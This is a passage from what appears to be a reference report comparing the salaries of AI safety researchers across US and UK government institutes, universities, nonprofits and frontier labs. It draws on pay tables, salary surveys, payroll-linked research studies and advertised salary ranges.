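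The limit applies to NIST's own bands. Its charts for Washington and San Francisco both stop at $197,200, even though San Francisco's locality percentage is much higher. The Washington chart also lists a two-week maximum of $7,559.20 for the top step of GS-15, which matches the annual limit. Federal payroll offices divide annual pay by 2,087 hours, so the capped hourly rate is $94.49, and 80 hours at that rate come to $7,559.20.

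The ceiling lowers the top of the ZP-V band by roughly $23,000 in Washington and $43,000 in San Francisco. This estimate assumes that without the ceiling, ZP-V would be as wide as a General Schedule grade, where the top step pays about 30% more than the bottom step. ZP-V would then reach about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco. The ceiling also leaves a ZP-V researcher in San Francisco only about $12,000 of room for pay rises.

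The scale grows slowly. *Salary Table 2026-SF*, from the federal government's personnel office (OPM), lists a total increase of 1% for 2026, so the locality percentage stayed the same. A CAISI researcher at the ceiling can get a raise only when the Executive Schedule rate goes up.

Some federal employees can earn more than $197,200 under other pay systems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000. That figure is for the government as a whole and is about a quarter higher than the maximum for the CAISI post.

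### University staff at NIST

Some people who work on AI at NIST are not federal employees, so the ZP bands do not apply to them. Under the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), a university employs the researcher and NIST pays the university through a cooperative agreement.

NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* is one such post and pays $60,000 to $120,000 a year. It requires a master's degree in computer science or equivalent experience, and hands-on work with at least two machine learning systems. Its top salary is $1,785 below the lowest in CAISI's February notice. The gap reflects the job as well as the employer, because the associate mainly drafts contributions to international AI standards, which the narrow definition of safety research would probably exclude. An analyst who finds the post by searching for "NIST" and "AI" could mistake it for a junior CAISI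 job.

CAISI has other ways of bringing people in. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers, and the Applied Systems team takes part in a research associateship programme through the National Academies. A guest researcher normally stays on the payroll of a university or company, so two people doing the same evaluation may be paid by different kinds of employer.

### Comparisons with lab pay

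Officials in both countries acknowledge competing for scarce people but seldom give a figure for the pay gap. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes AISI's candidates as among "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields", who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's remedy was faster hiring, and the document does not mention pay. NIST's notice refers to a "severe shortage of candidates", which is the legal ground for hiring without the usual ranking of applicants.

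*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the pay cap for most US federal workers. If that refers to the 2026 cap, twice the cap is about $394,000.

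Because this compares total compensation with a cap on basic pay, it shows that the ceiling prevents the government from matching the labs' full packages, but it is weaker evidence of the gap in base salaries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) likewise argues that, expense aside, pay ceilings would probably prevent the government from keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries. It recommends arrangements for calling in outside experts during a crisis.

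### Where hires land in a band

According to AISI's September notice, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which is the whole scale. The average would be around £90,000 if most of AISI's researchers were at Level 4 and around £130,000 if most were at Level 6, but its advertisements do not break down its more than 100 technical staff by level.

Some evidence suggests that new staff start low within a level. Under DSIT's standard terms, attached to both the June 2024 and April 2026 notices, new staff are expected to join on the minimum of the pay band. If this rule applies to the full salary, a new Level 5 researcher would start on £105,000, not the £110,000 midpoint. But the April notice also says that an "internal benchmarking process" will be explained to each candidate, which suggests room for judgement. The rule may apply only to the base salary, which would explain why each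 level has a single base figure.

The pay bands don't cover everyone who works at AISI. The 2024 notice for a senior research scientist offered temporary contracts, loans from other departments and secondments, for 12 to 24 months. The home employer usually keeps paying someone on secondment, so a university lecturer or a lab engineer could spend a year at AISI on a salary outside its scale. AISI also uses consulting contracts, under which benefits can differ. The Commission lets AISI make some appointments without open competition, so a few jobs may never have been publicly advertised.

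CAISI's posts are similarly hard to compare. Appointments can last up to four years without a new competition and may begin with a one-year trial period. A researcher might reasonably want higher pay for that uncertainty, but the pay band doesn't account for it. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* also states that only US citizens can be employed, which shrinks the pool of candidates in a field where many researchers come from abroad.

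DSIT suggests that applicants save a copy of the job advertisement because it will disappear once the vacancy closes. Much of the history of AISI's pay scale therefore survives only on commercial job boards, which copy notices and sometimes add errors. One board's copy of the CAISI notice has the correct range at the top, followed by a box that labels the job GS-12 with a base salary of $74,441 to $96,770. The board apparently took the grade from the experience requirement. A program that collected salaries from the box would understate the bottom of the range by more than $47,000.

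None of CAISI's six teams was hiring when NIST updated its careers page on 30 September 2026. Pay may change while there are no new vacancy notices, but until hiring resumes, outsiders have to work from the February range and NIST's yearly pay charts.

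## University salary surveys and public pay records

Universities pay by rank, but the United States has no national pay scale for professors. The closest substitute is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974. It covers PhD-granting departments of computer science, computer engineering and information in the United States and Canada.

### Who answers the Taulbee Survey

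The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 141 of the 226 invited departments completed the main questionnaire and 134 completed a separate salary questionnaire. The response rate rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, but only because the association invited fewer departments. The number that responded fell from 157 to 141. A change in the median salary from one year to the next may therefore just mean that different departments replied.

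The association thinks larger and more research-intensive departments may respond more consistently. Most academic safety research probably happens in such departments, so this possible bias matters less here than it would in a census of computing departments.

The table gives American salaries as of 10 July 2025, from the association's *Faculty Salaries*.

| Role | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
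|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant professor | $107,249 | $116,533 | $131,032 | $143,467 | $156,271 |
| Associate professor | $122,622 | $131,107 | $149,014 | $165,560 | $183,724 |
| Full professor | $155,966 | $176,985 | $203,943 | $237,659 | $272,983 |
| Researcher | $69,344 | $105,000 | $126,250 | $162,756 | $200,765 |
| Postdoc | $53,587 | $60,108 | $66,504 | $73,820 | $79,466 |

Assistant professors usually work for five to nine years before the university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. Associate professors have normally passed that review, and full professor is the top rank. "Researcher" means someone with a PhD whose main job is research, typically on a grant-funded, fixed-term contract. This category is the closest match to a research job at a nonprofit, but only 39 departments reported any researchers, 233 in total.

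The percentiles compare departments' average salaries at each rank. Departments could submit either individual salaries or an average for each rank, and the association averaged the individual salaries. A department with nine full professors on $180,000 and one on $400,000 therefore counts as $202,000. The 90th percentile for full professors, $272,983, is the average at a high-paying department, where the best-paid AI researcher could earn far more.

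Private universities pay computer science faculty more than public ones do. The median for assistant professors is $146,583 at private universities and $129,374 at public ones, and for full professors it is $229,827 and $201,235. Research intensity makes a bigger difference at senior level. Full professors have a median of about $211,000 at the universities that do the most research (the "R1" group) and $159,000 at those in the next group down.

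### From nine months to a year

The American figures in the table are supposed to be nine-month salaries. In its questionnaire, *Taulbee Salary Survey 2025* (2025), the association tells American departments to include extra pay for teaching and research but leave out summer support and supplements for administrative work. Canadian departments report twelve months' pay in Canadian dollars, and the association lists them separately.

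A professor can usually add to the nine-month salary by charging summer months to a research grant at the same monthly rate. An assistant professor on the median salary of $131,032 earns $14,559 a month, so two months of summer pay bring the total to $160,150 and three months bring it to $174,709. A professor without a grant may get no summer pay.

The same two months of summer pay would raise a full professor's median from $203,943 to about $249,000. METR's technical staff had a median total of about $232,000 in 2024, so the median full professor earns more than that only with the summer pay.

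Professors can also earn money from outside work, and many universities let them spend about a day a week on it. If the assistant professor consulted for 30 days a year at $2,000 a day, a hypothetical but plausible fee, this would add $60,000 and bring the total, including two months' summer pay, to about $220,000. The Taulbee Survey would still record this person's salary as $131,032.

Some professors instead cut their university hours and take a part-time post at a company. An assistant professor who earned half the median university salary ($65,516) and half of the lowest base salary in Anthropic's alignment advertisement ($157,500 of $315,000) would make about $223,000 before any summer pay or shares. The survey would probably exclude this professor, because departments must omit anyone who has negotiated a reduced appointment. It is therefore most likely to miss the academics with the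 closest ties to frontier labs.

The *Annual Surveys* from CUPA-HR, an American association of university personnel staff, collect tenure-track salaries on a nine- to ten-month basis. An analyst who treats a ten-month salary as a nine-month one when scaling it up to a year will overstate annual pay by 11%.

### Postdocs and doctoral students

It is safer not to convert the Taulbee figure for postdocs, $66,504, from nine months' pay to twelve. The conversion would give about $88,700, which is hard to reconcile with official figures. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, asks people finishing doctorates what they expect to earn. In *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, it reports a median of $70,000 for those who received computing doctorates in 2024 and had a postdoc lined up in the United States.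 Postdocs generally work all year, so many departments probably enter twelve months' pay even though they are instructed to enter nine.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported a lower figure in *STEM*, published in April 2026. The median was about $62,200 for postdocs paid from federal grants to universities, based on data from 45 of the 50 universities that spend the most on research. This figure covers all the sciences. In 2023, computing accounted for only about 2% of federally funded postdocs and biology for more than half, so the NCSES figure is a better guide to postdoc pay in AI safety.

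GAO estimated that graduate researchers on such grants earned about $36,000 a year. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid $37,000, plus an allowance for education costs. GAO had to ask universities for their data because no central record of student pay exists, and it recommended that the foundation look into collecting this data.

Computing students seem to earn about the same. The association's *Graduate Support* reports a median nine-month stipend of $27,450 for research assistants, or $36,600 when scaled to a full year. Research assistants get a median of $26,000 at public computer science departments and $39,050 at private ones. At a tenth of the departments that reported, the average first-year stipend was $14,459 or less.

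For 2026–27, UW–Madison (2025) set minimum stipends of $30,614 for teaching assistants over the academic year and $37,417 for research assistants over the full year. The second figure is higher because the appointment is longer, and it is exactly eleven ninths of the first, the same ratio as a professor's nine-month salary plus two summer months to the nine-month salary alone. Both stipends are for half-time appointments, and students also get free tuition and health insurance. The stipend alone therefore understates what a student costs a safety group, and an hourly rate that assumes full-time work would understate the pay per contracted hour.

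The official figures also give a rough idea of how much less academia pays. Computing graduates going into university jobs other than postdocs expected a median salary of $100,000, compared with $180,000 for those going into industry. The industry figure almost matches the 2023 median of $185,000 for all computing doctorate holders working full-time in the US, at any age and in any sector, according to NCSES's *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers*.

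A note under the $180,000 figure defines "industry" to include government and nonprofits, but this is probably wrong. The same table's "industry" figures for biology and agriculture are identical to the company-only figures in NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*, which lists lower salaries for government and nonprofits in separate columns. An analyst who trusted the note would take $180,000 as typical of nonprofits too.

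### British universities and the Turing Institute

Britain has a national university pay spine, which is a numbered list of salaries. Each university decides which points on the spine belong to which of its grades. Postdocs are commonly paid at points in the thirties. Birkbeck's *Single Pay Spine for HE Academic and Professional Services Staff 2025-2026* lists point 30 at £38,784 and point 35 at £44,746 from August 2025. Universities can extend the spine for senior staff, and Heriot-Watt University's runs to at least point 75, at £110,109.

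For 2026–27 the employers offered a 2% rise on every point on the pay scale. The five unions rejected the offer, but in October the employers' association told universities to pay it anyway, according to Times Higher Education's *UK universities told to implement 2 per cent pay uplift* (2026). The rise takes point 35 to about £45,640. Under the offer letter, published by the Scottish teaching union EIS, universities can delay the rise for up to 11 months without back pay, so postdocs on the same point at different universities may have different salaries for most of the year.

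Some universities negotiate pay on their own, so the national pay spine doesn't show what they pay. Imperial College London's *Joint Trade Union Response* reports an agreed rise of 3.5% for the same year, with a minimum of £1,500 for full-time staff.

The Alan Turing Institute also sets its own salaries, which are close to university ones. Its range for research associates, £45,505 to £51,465, starts just above point 35. In June 2026 the institute advertised for an "Offensive Security Researcher", on a two-year contract, to run experiments on how AI could help hackers. The job had the same salary range, even though it was much closer to safety research than most of the institute's work and candidates had to be eligible for the top level of British security vetting.

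More senior posts pay moderately more. The Alan Turing Institute offered £66,482 to £77,761 in July for a role in its research centre for defence AI. Its advertisement for a senior data scientist working on radio signals gave two ranges, £54,612 to £65,890 at the top and £54,612 to £62,381 in the terms further down, so the maximum at the top may be £3,509 too high.

### Looking up a research group

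Surveys give averages for whole departments, but many American states make public universities disclose what they pay each employee. An analyst can use these records to look up the members of a group known for safety research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for instance, is at the University of California, Berkeley, and the university publishes each employee's name, campus, job title and yearly pay.

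A reader can take names from the group's staff page, find them in the records for the right campus, and check that the job titles fit. California's records separate regular pay from "other pay", which includes summer salary. If a professor has regular pay of $210,000 and other pay of $46,667, the second amount is two ninths of the first, so it is very likely two months of summer salary. Other pay that isn't a whole number of ninths of regular pay may include something else, such as a supplement for running a department.

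As on Form 990, part-year pay can look like a yearly salary, for instance if a professor spent six months on unpaid leave at a company. Checking two or three consecutive years can help reveal this. A group's page may also list affiliates paid by another university or a charity. Students are even harder to trace, because California hides the names of student employees and fellowships may not be paid as wages through payroll.

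State disclosure laws generally don't cover private universities such as Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, so public pay records leave them out. These universities do file Form 990, but below the leadership it lists only a few of the highest-paid employees, who tend to be surgeons, sports coaches and investment managers rather than professors.

Leaving out private universities lowers the estimate. If half of all full professors in safety research worked at private universities, and they earned the Taulbee medians, average pay would be about $215,500. An analyst using only the public records would get $201,235, roughly 7% too little. The error could be larger, since a private university competing with labs for an AI specialist may pay well above its department's average.

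### Research field and tenure

None of these sources has a category for AI safety. According to the association's *Appendix*, the Taulbee salary tables divide staff by rank, type of department, and public or private control. The survey records the specialties of people finishing doctorates but has no salary table by research field. Competition from companies probably pushes AI salaries above the computer science average, though the survey doesn't measure the difference.

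Neither the university records nor the surveys include outside income. Payroll data that cover second jobs can include some of it, so they are better for measuring the earnings gap between universities and industry.

Salary figures don't include the value of tenure. Suppose a nonprofit researcher earning $250,000 has a one in ten chance each year of losing the job and then going six months without pay. That risk costs an average of 5% of a year's salary, so the job is worth about as much as a perfectly secure one at $237,500. Someone who strongly dislikes risk, or who values the freedom to choose research topics, would accept a much lower salary than that in a tenured job. A researcher whom several labs were trying to hire might think tenure worth almost nothing. Assistant professors don't have tenure yet, and postdocs and grant-funded researchers have no claim to it, so they earn the lower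 university salary without the security.

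## Payroll records linked to research papers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched the names on research papers to confidential payroll data at the US Census Bureau to track the earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Salary surveys lose track of researchers who leave universities. Payroll records can show their pay at the next employer but not what they study, which the papers supply. No earlier dataset had combined publications with payroll records for AI researchers.

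### Matching names to payrolls

The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that lists each author's name and institution. The pay data come from the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics data (LEHD). American employers report every worker's earnings to state unemployment insurance offices each quarter, and LEHD combines these reports. LEHD covers more than 95% of private-sector employment.

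A paper doesn't give its authors' dates of birth or home addresses, so a name could match many people. Suppose a paper lists a Maria Lopez at Stanford. The researchers first search Census records for everyone of that name living within 50 miles of the university. They then find Stanford in the Census Bureau's register of businesses, using its tax number or, if they don't have that, its name and location. Finally, they look for a Maria Lopez who was on Stanford's payroll within two years of the paper's publication.

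This procedure matched 63% of author entries (one entry per author per paper) and at least one author on 81% of papers. Someone with ten papers has ten entries and needs only one match to get into the data, so the 63% is not the share of researchers found. The search misses people who live far from the institution on their paper, or who list an honorary post there. Wrong matches are also possible, since about 16% of authors have only a single letter for a first or last name. Checking the employer helps least at very large companies, where "J. Smith" could be a researcher or a salesperson. The match rate hardly changed over the two decades, so changes in coverage are unlikely to explain the trends in pay.

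Akcigit and colleagues count someone as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimization or data science. This leaves out a physicist with ten physics papers and six on machine learning, but could include a specialist in optimizing airline schedules. People enter the data with their first paper and stay in it even if they never publish again.

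### Which jobs and earnings count

The study classifies researchers as working in academia if their main employer is a college, university, professional school, or business or computer training school. It classifies all others as working in "industry", including those at charities, hospitals and technology companies. Hospitals and other health employers were a common destination for researchers who left universities after age 45.

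The researchers count the job that pays most as a person's main job. The assistant professor in the earlier example, who split their time equally between a university and a lab, would therefore count as an industry researcher earning the lab's $157,500. Because LEHD doesn't record hours, this person would look like a full-time employee on a modest salary. People who start or leave a job partway through a quarter would cause a similar problem, so the researchers use only quarters in which the person also worked for the same employer in the quarters before and after.

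Unlike the Taulbee Survey, the payroll figures include summer salary and administrative supplements if the university pays them as wages. They leave out most outside income, such as consulting fees, which companies report on a different tax form that state unemployment offices never receive. Second jobs on a company payroll appear in LEHD, but the main earnings figures exclude them. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9% had a second job outside academia in 2001–2016 and 11.5% did in 2017–2021. The share of earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

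Payroll records count equity when it becomes taxable as wages, normally when shares vest or an employee exercises options. They exclude unexercised options and capital gains, so Akcigit and colleagues conclude that their figures for the top of industry are probably somewhat too low. Timing can also distort the figures for individual years. If an engineer exercises four years' worth of options at once, the records will show unusually high pay for that year, and the amount will depend on the share price that month. At a private company, staff can hold valuable shares for years before any of that value appears in payroll records.

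### Pay at the top

The table gives yearly earnings in June 2015 dollars. Prices in 2021 were about 14% higher, so $1.94 million in the table is about $2.2 million in 2021 dollars.

| Position among AI researchers in the sector | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99th percentile ("top 1%") | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
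| 90th percentile ("top 10%") | $183,500 | $185,700 | $236,300 | $517,300 |

The study's best-known claim is that the top 1% in industry earn $1.5 million more than "comparable academics", a fivefold increase since 2001. The gap in the first row grew 5.3-fold, from $294,000 in 2001 to $1,548,000 in 2021. Top industry pay itself slightly more than tripled, rising from twice the top university figure to almost five times that figure.

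These figures are thresholds, so $1.94 million is roughly the least that someone in the top 1% earned, and that group's average must be higher. Census confidentiality rules don't allow the exact threshold to be published, so the researchers average the earnings of the person at the 99th percentile with those of the five people on either side. The top 1% in industry included about 35 people in the first years of the data and about 225 by around 2020.

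"Comparable" means only that both people are at the same percentile of their own sector. The study does not match them by age, publications or type of work. An academic earning $392,000 could be a dean or a business school professor whom no AI company was trying to hire.

The pay gap is less dramatic at the 90th percentile, which is probably more relevant to most researchers. Industry paid $53,000 more than universities at that level in 2001 and $332,000 more in 2021, while university pay at that level rose by only 1%.

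The change was much smaller for scientists in general. Akcigit and colleagues report that the gap at the 99th percentile grew by 75% across all fields, but they calculated this from rounded numbers. The more exact figures in their appendix give 66%.

### Average pay

The study publishes average earnings for men and women separately, again in 2015 dollars.

| | Universities, 2001–2010 | Universities, 2011–2021 | Industry, 2001–2010 | Industry, 2011–2021 |
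|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | $99,000 | $93,000 | $120,000 | $158,000 |
| Women | $79,000 | $77,000 | $88,000 | $113,000 |

In the later period, men in industry earned 70% more than men at universities, and women in industry earned 47% more than women at universities. Women made up roughly a fifth of the industry group and a quarter of the university group. Weighting men's and women's pay by these shares gives averages of about $147,000 in industry and $89,000 at universities.

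The researchers calculated the industry averages in the table by taking the mean of the logarithm of pay and converting it back to dollars, which gives less weight to very high earners. For the five salaries in the first section's example, where one person earned far more than the other four, this method gives $231,000, compared with an ordinary mean of $312,000. The averages in the table are therefore lower than ordinary means would be, and can't be compared directly with ordinary means from other sources.

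Average pay for academic AI researchers rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, but fell 22% after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, official figures for faculty in all subjects fell by less than 1%. Akcigit and colleagues think the difference is mostly because the field's growth brought in more doctoral students and adjunct teachers, which is another reason the university averages are low. The $87,000 average supports their explanation, since it is far below what computer science departments pay even assistant professors. The 22% fall therefore does not show that AI professors' pay fell by that much.

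### What a move to industry pays

An average can't show how much a particular academic would gain by leaving. The university group includes many students and junior staff, and its average falls if the people with the best prospects leave, even though nobody's pay has changed.

Akcigit and colleagues therefore also compared people who left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university job to another in the same period. They measured how much each group's pay changed and took the difference, comparing people of the same age and field who moved in the same year. They used pay two years before the move as the baseline, because someone looking for a job might cut back on work in the year just before it.

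By this measure, the leavers' pay was 34% higher relative to the academic movers in the year of the move, and the advantage grew to 45%, 57% and 63% over the next three years. The widely quoted 63% is the third-year figure, with a margin of error from about 54% to 73%. The gain averaged 46% over all four years. Among scientists in all fields, the third-year gain was 23%.

The 63% is on top of whatever people gain by changing universities. If the academic movers' pay rose by 20%, the leavers' pay would have risen by about 96% (1.2 × 1.63 ≈ 1.96).

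This comparison is better evidence of how a move affects pay than the gap between averages, even though the two percentages are close. It compares each person's later pay with their own earlier pay, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability. It also includes only people who changed jobs, so it avoids comparing people who look for new work with people who stay. The two groups' pay showed no clear sign of diverging before the move.

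The two groups started on very different salaries, however. The appendix gives average baseline earnings as logarithms, 9.56 for the leavers and 10.02 for the academic movers. These make sense only as quarterly pay, and work out to about $57,000 and $90,000 a year, so the leavers started on 37% less. A relative gain of 63% would put them about 3% above the academic movers three years after the move (0.63 × 1.63 ≈ 1.03). This is a rough calculation, because the starting salaries are simple group averages, not adjusted for age or field. It still suggests that many leavers were postdocs or other junior researchers who caught up with better-paid academics, so the 63% is a poor guide to what an established professor would gain.

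Three years after the move, the leavers were publishing 64% fewer papers a year relative to the academic movers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security, 2026, first published in *Nature*) cites research in which industry jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20% below similar jobs that prohibited it. Suppose an academic earning $100,000 could earn $163,000 at a company that bans publishing. If they value the freedom to publish that much, the new job is equivalent to one at about $130,000 that allows it, and the gain is nearer 30% than 63%.

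### Which academics leave

Comparing changes in pay controls for fixed differences between people, but not for events just before a move. A researcher might write a paper that suddenly attracts companies' interest, then leave for a much higher salary. The university would probably have been slower to reward the paper, so the researcher's earlier pay wouldn't reflect it. Part of the 63% would then be a reward for the paper, and an academic without a similar success couldn't expect the same offer.

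A second study from 2026, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, gives good reason to think this happens. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu matched 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences to their online career profiles. Some had submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that makes its rejected submissions and referees' scores public. Decisions on papers with middling scores are partly luck, so the researchers could compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs.

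Miserocchi and colleagues have no earnings data, so they can't confirm the size of the pay gap, but they find the same movement of people. Among computer science PhDs who graduated in 2005, 5% were at one of the six companies three years later, and 26% were in tenured or tenure-track posts. For those who graduated in 2020, the shares were 11% and 15%. They say their results are consistent with the rise in top earnings in the payroll data.

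The two studies seem to disagree about how productive the leavers were, probably because they compare different people. In the payroll study, leavers were publishing 2.1 papers a year at baseline, and academic movers 3.4. Miserocchi and colleagues find that people who went to the six companies had been publishing more than those who took tenure-track jobs, especially in AI. The payroll study's academic movers had already spent at least four years at universities, whereas many new tenure-track professors come almost straight from a doctorate or postdoc. The payroll study's leavers also went to every kind of employer, not just the companies that compete hardest for researchers.

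Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), likewise found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. According to Schneier on Security, their model implies that a researcher about five years into a career whose work was among the most cited was 100 times as likely to move to industry in the next year as one ten years in with average citations.

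The 63% averages frontier labs together with hospitals and small firms, so it probably understates what someone gains by joining a lab. But the labs choose unusually strong candidates, so an average academic couldn't count on the same gain.

The comparison also leaves out people who returned to academia in the year they left or the three years after. Akcigit and colleagues report that about 70% of AI researchers who left stayed in industry over five years. If those who returned tended to do badly at companies, excluding them would make leaving look more profitable than it was.

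### Safety researchers in the payroll data

The records stop in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, and the job moves in the comparison stop in 2018. In 2021, METR wasn't yet a separate charity, neither AISI nor CAISI existed, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. But the study's abstract describes what top researchers "now earn". The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, which published the working paper, also gives the $1.94 million figure in its summary without a year, so a reader could easily take it for pay in 2026.

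None of the seven fields is AI safety, so a paper on deceptive language models would most likely count as machine learning. Even if the data had included all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, they would have made up less than 2% of the 34,000 AI researchers it covers around 2020. LEHD can't separate them by job either, because it records workers' industry but not their occupation, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. A researcher who became a product manager would still count as an AI researcher in industry. The center also says a growing number of states have started to collect job titles and hours.

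The definition of industry matters more for this subject than for AI as a whole. The study would count a professor who left for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as having moved to industry, just like one who joined Google. There are too few such people to affect an average based on more than 20,000, but the study can't be used to compare labs with nonprofits or to isolate the gap between labs and universities. Federal agencies generally don't report wages through the state system, so someone who left a university for NIST might not appear in the data.

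Safety researchers who publish only on company websites or forums may also be missing, because the data include only people with a paper in the publications database. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg propose finding people through research grants instead. University payroll records show whom each federal grant supports, and state employment records can show where those people work later and what they earn. Lane and colleagues identified 3,143 leaders of National Science Foundation grants who had also presented at major AI conferences. The grant records linked these leaders to more than 46,000 other people, including about 30,000 students and trainees, many of whom may never publish.

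Lane and colleagues were testing the link to later earnings in Ohio. Their early results suggest that people in "AI industries" earn more on average than other workers, but Lane and colleagues don't say how much more. The method could find a student who worked on a safety grant and then joined a lab without publishing anything, but it would miss people who entered the field without grant-funded university work.

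## Job advertisements and visa wage records

Private employers mostly kept salaries to themselves until American states began to require pay ranges in job advertisements. These ranges are now the most current public evidence of the base salaries that frontier labs offer safety researchers. They also allow comparisons between pay for safety work and pay for other research at the same lab.

### Pay-transparency laws

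Colorado's law took effect in January 2021 and applies to any employer with at least one employee in the state. An advertisement must give the salary or salary range and a general description of benefits and other compensation. Since 2024 it must also give the expected application deadline, unless the employer accepts applications continuously.

California followed in January 2023, for employers with 15 or more staff. Since January 2026 its law has defined the range as a good-faith estimate of what the employer reasonably expects to pay on hiring, so a lab shouldn't include pay that depends on later promotions. New York State's law has applied since September 2023 to employers with four or more staff. They must publish the minimum and maximum they believe to be accurate at the time, even for a job in another state if it reports to a New York office.

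California's size threshold exempts nonprofits as small as Redwood Research, which reported pay for only three people in 2024, from publishing pay ranges in job advertisements. They must still give a range to an applicant who asks.

Equity can be worth more than salary for a lab researcher, but California, New York and Colorado don't require employers to state its value in job advertisements. California and New York define the pay range as salary or hourly wages, and Colorado requires only a description of other compensation, so an employer can write "offers equity" without giving an amount. California counts shares as wages in equal-pay claims but does not apply that definition to advertisements.

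The European Union adopted a pay-transparency directive in 2023. It requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or its range early enough for an informed negotiation, though not necessarily in the advertisement. The directive binds private employers only once their country has written it into national law. The deadline was 7 June 2026, and many countries missed it. The Dutch government, for example, planned to apply its law from January 2027. The directive doesn't cover Britain, where several labs and AISI employ safety researchers.

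### The $445,000 safety job

In May 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI would pay up to $445,000 for a researcher to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the story dated 24 May, *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, which credited Business Insider with the story, put the bottom of the range at $295,000. A job board on the Effective Altruism website listed the same range.

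The reports were right at the time, but by October OpenAI's advertisement for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* listed $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, up 29% at the minimum and 12% at the maximum. The job may have changed too. The job board's summary in May mentioned defences against data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). The October version does not list these, but adds methods for verifying that developers keep to future safety agreements.

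The headlines made the pay look more unusual than it was. OpenAI offered the same $295,000 to $445,000 in June for research on misalignment, and OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* still had that range in late November, for work on making models reason better. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.)

Anthropic has changed the advertised pay range for its alignment job more than once. A 2024 version of the advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, gave $280,000 to $600,000. A later version gave $315,000 to $340,000, the range cited in the first section of this reference, and by March 2026 the range was $350,000 to $500,000. The minimum rose each time, but the midpoint fell from $440,000 to $327,500 and then rose to $425,000, mostly because the width of the range changed. A change in the midpoint alone is therefore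 weak evidence of a change in pay.

### Advertised base salaries in 2026

The table compares three labs' safety research jobs with METR's advertisement for an infrastructure engineer. The OpenAI job comes from the company's own advertisement, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and the Google DeepMind job comes from a job board's copy of *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

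| Employer | Job | Base salary | Midpoint | Midpoint relative to METR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | $440,000 | 23% higher |
| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer or scientist | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | 19% higher |
| METR | Infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 | $357,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | $213,500 | 40% lower |

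These figures broadly support METR's claim that its base salaries are competitive with top labs', although the METR job is not research and requires eight years' experience. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, updated August 2026) lists four or more years' experience and the same $350,000 to $500,000 range as the alignment job. The pay gap between Anthropic and METR is probably wider than 19% for people with equal experience.

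Other nonprofits pay less than METR or hire too few people for a comparison. Anthropic's current minimum is nearly 2.5 times what FAR.AI's two researchers received in 2024, though two years of pay growth could account for some of the difference. That minimum is only 8% more than Redwood's best-paid technical employee received that year.

Google's low figures understate its researchers' total pay. According to an advertisement for a senior research scientist, they cover base salary only, with bonus, equity and benefits on top. A large listed company can pay much of the total in shares that staff can sell as soon as they vest. On base salary alone, Google DeepMind's range overlaps CAISI's, and METR pays far more than DeepMind.

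Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000 in February. The bottom of that range is 1.7 times the £145,000 that AISI pays at its highest technical level. The comparison is closer than most because both employers were hiring for technical safety research in the same city and year, but it excludes Anthropic's shares and the civil-service pension.

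### Safety and other research in the same lab

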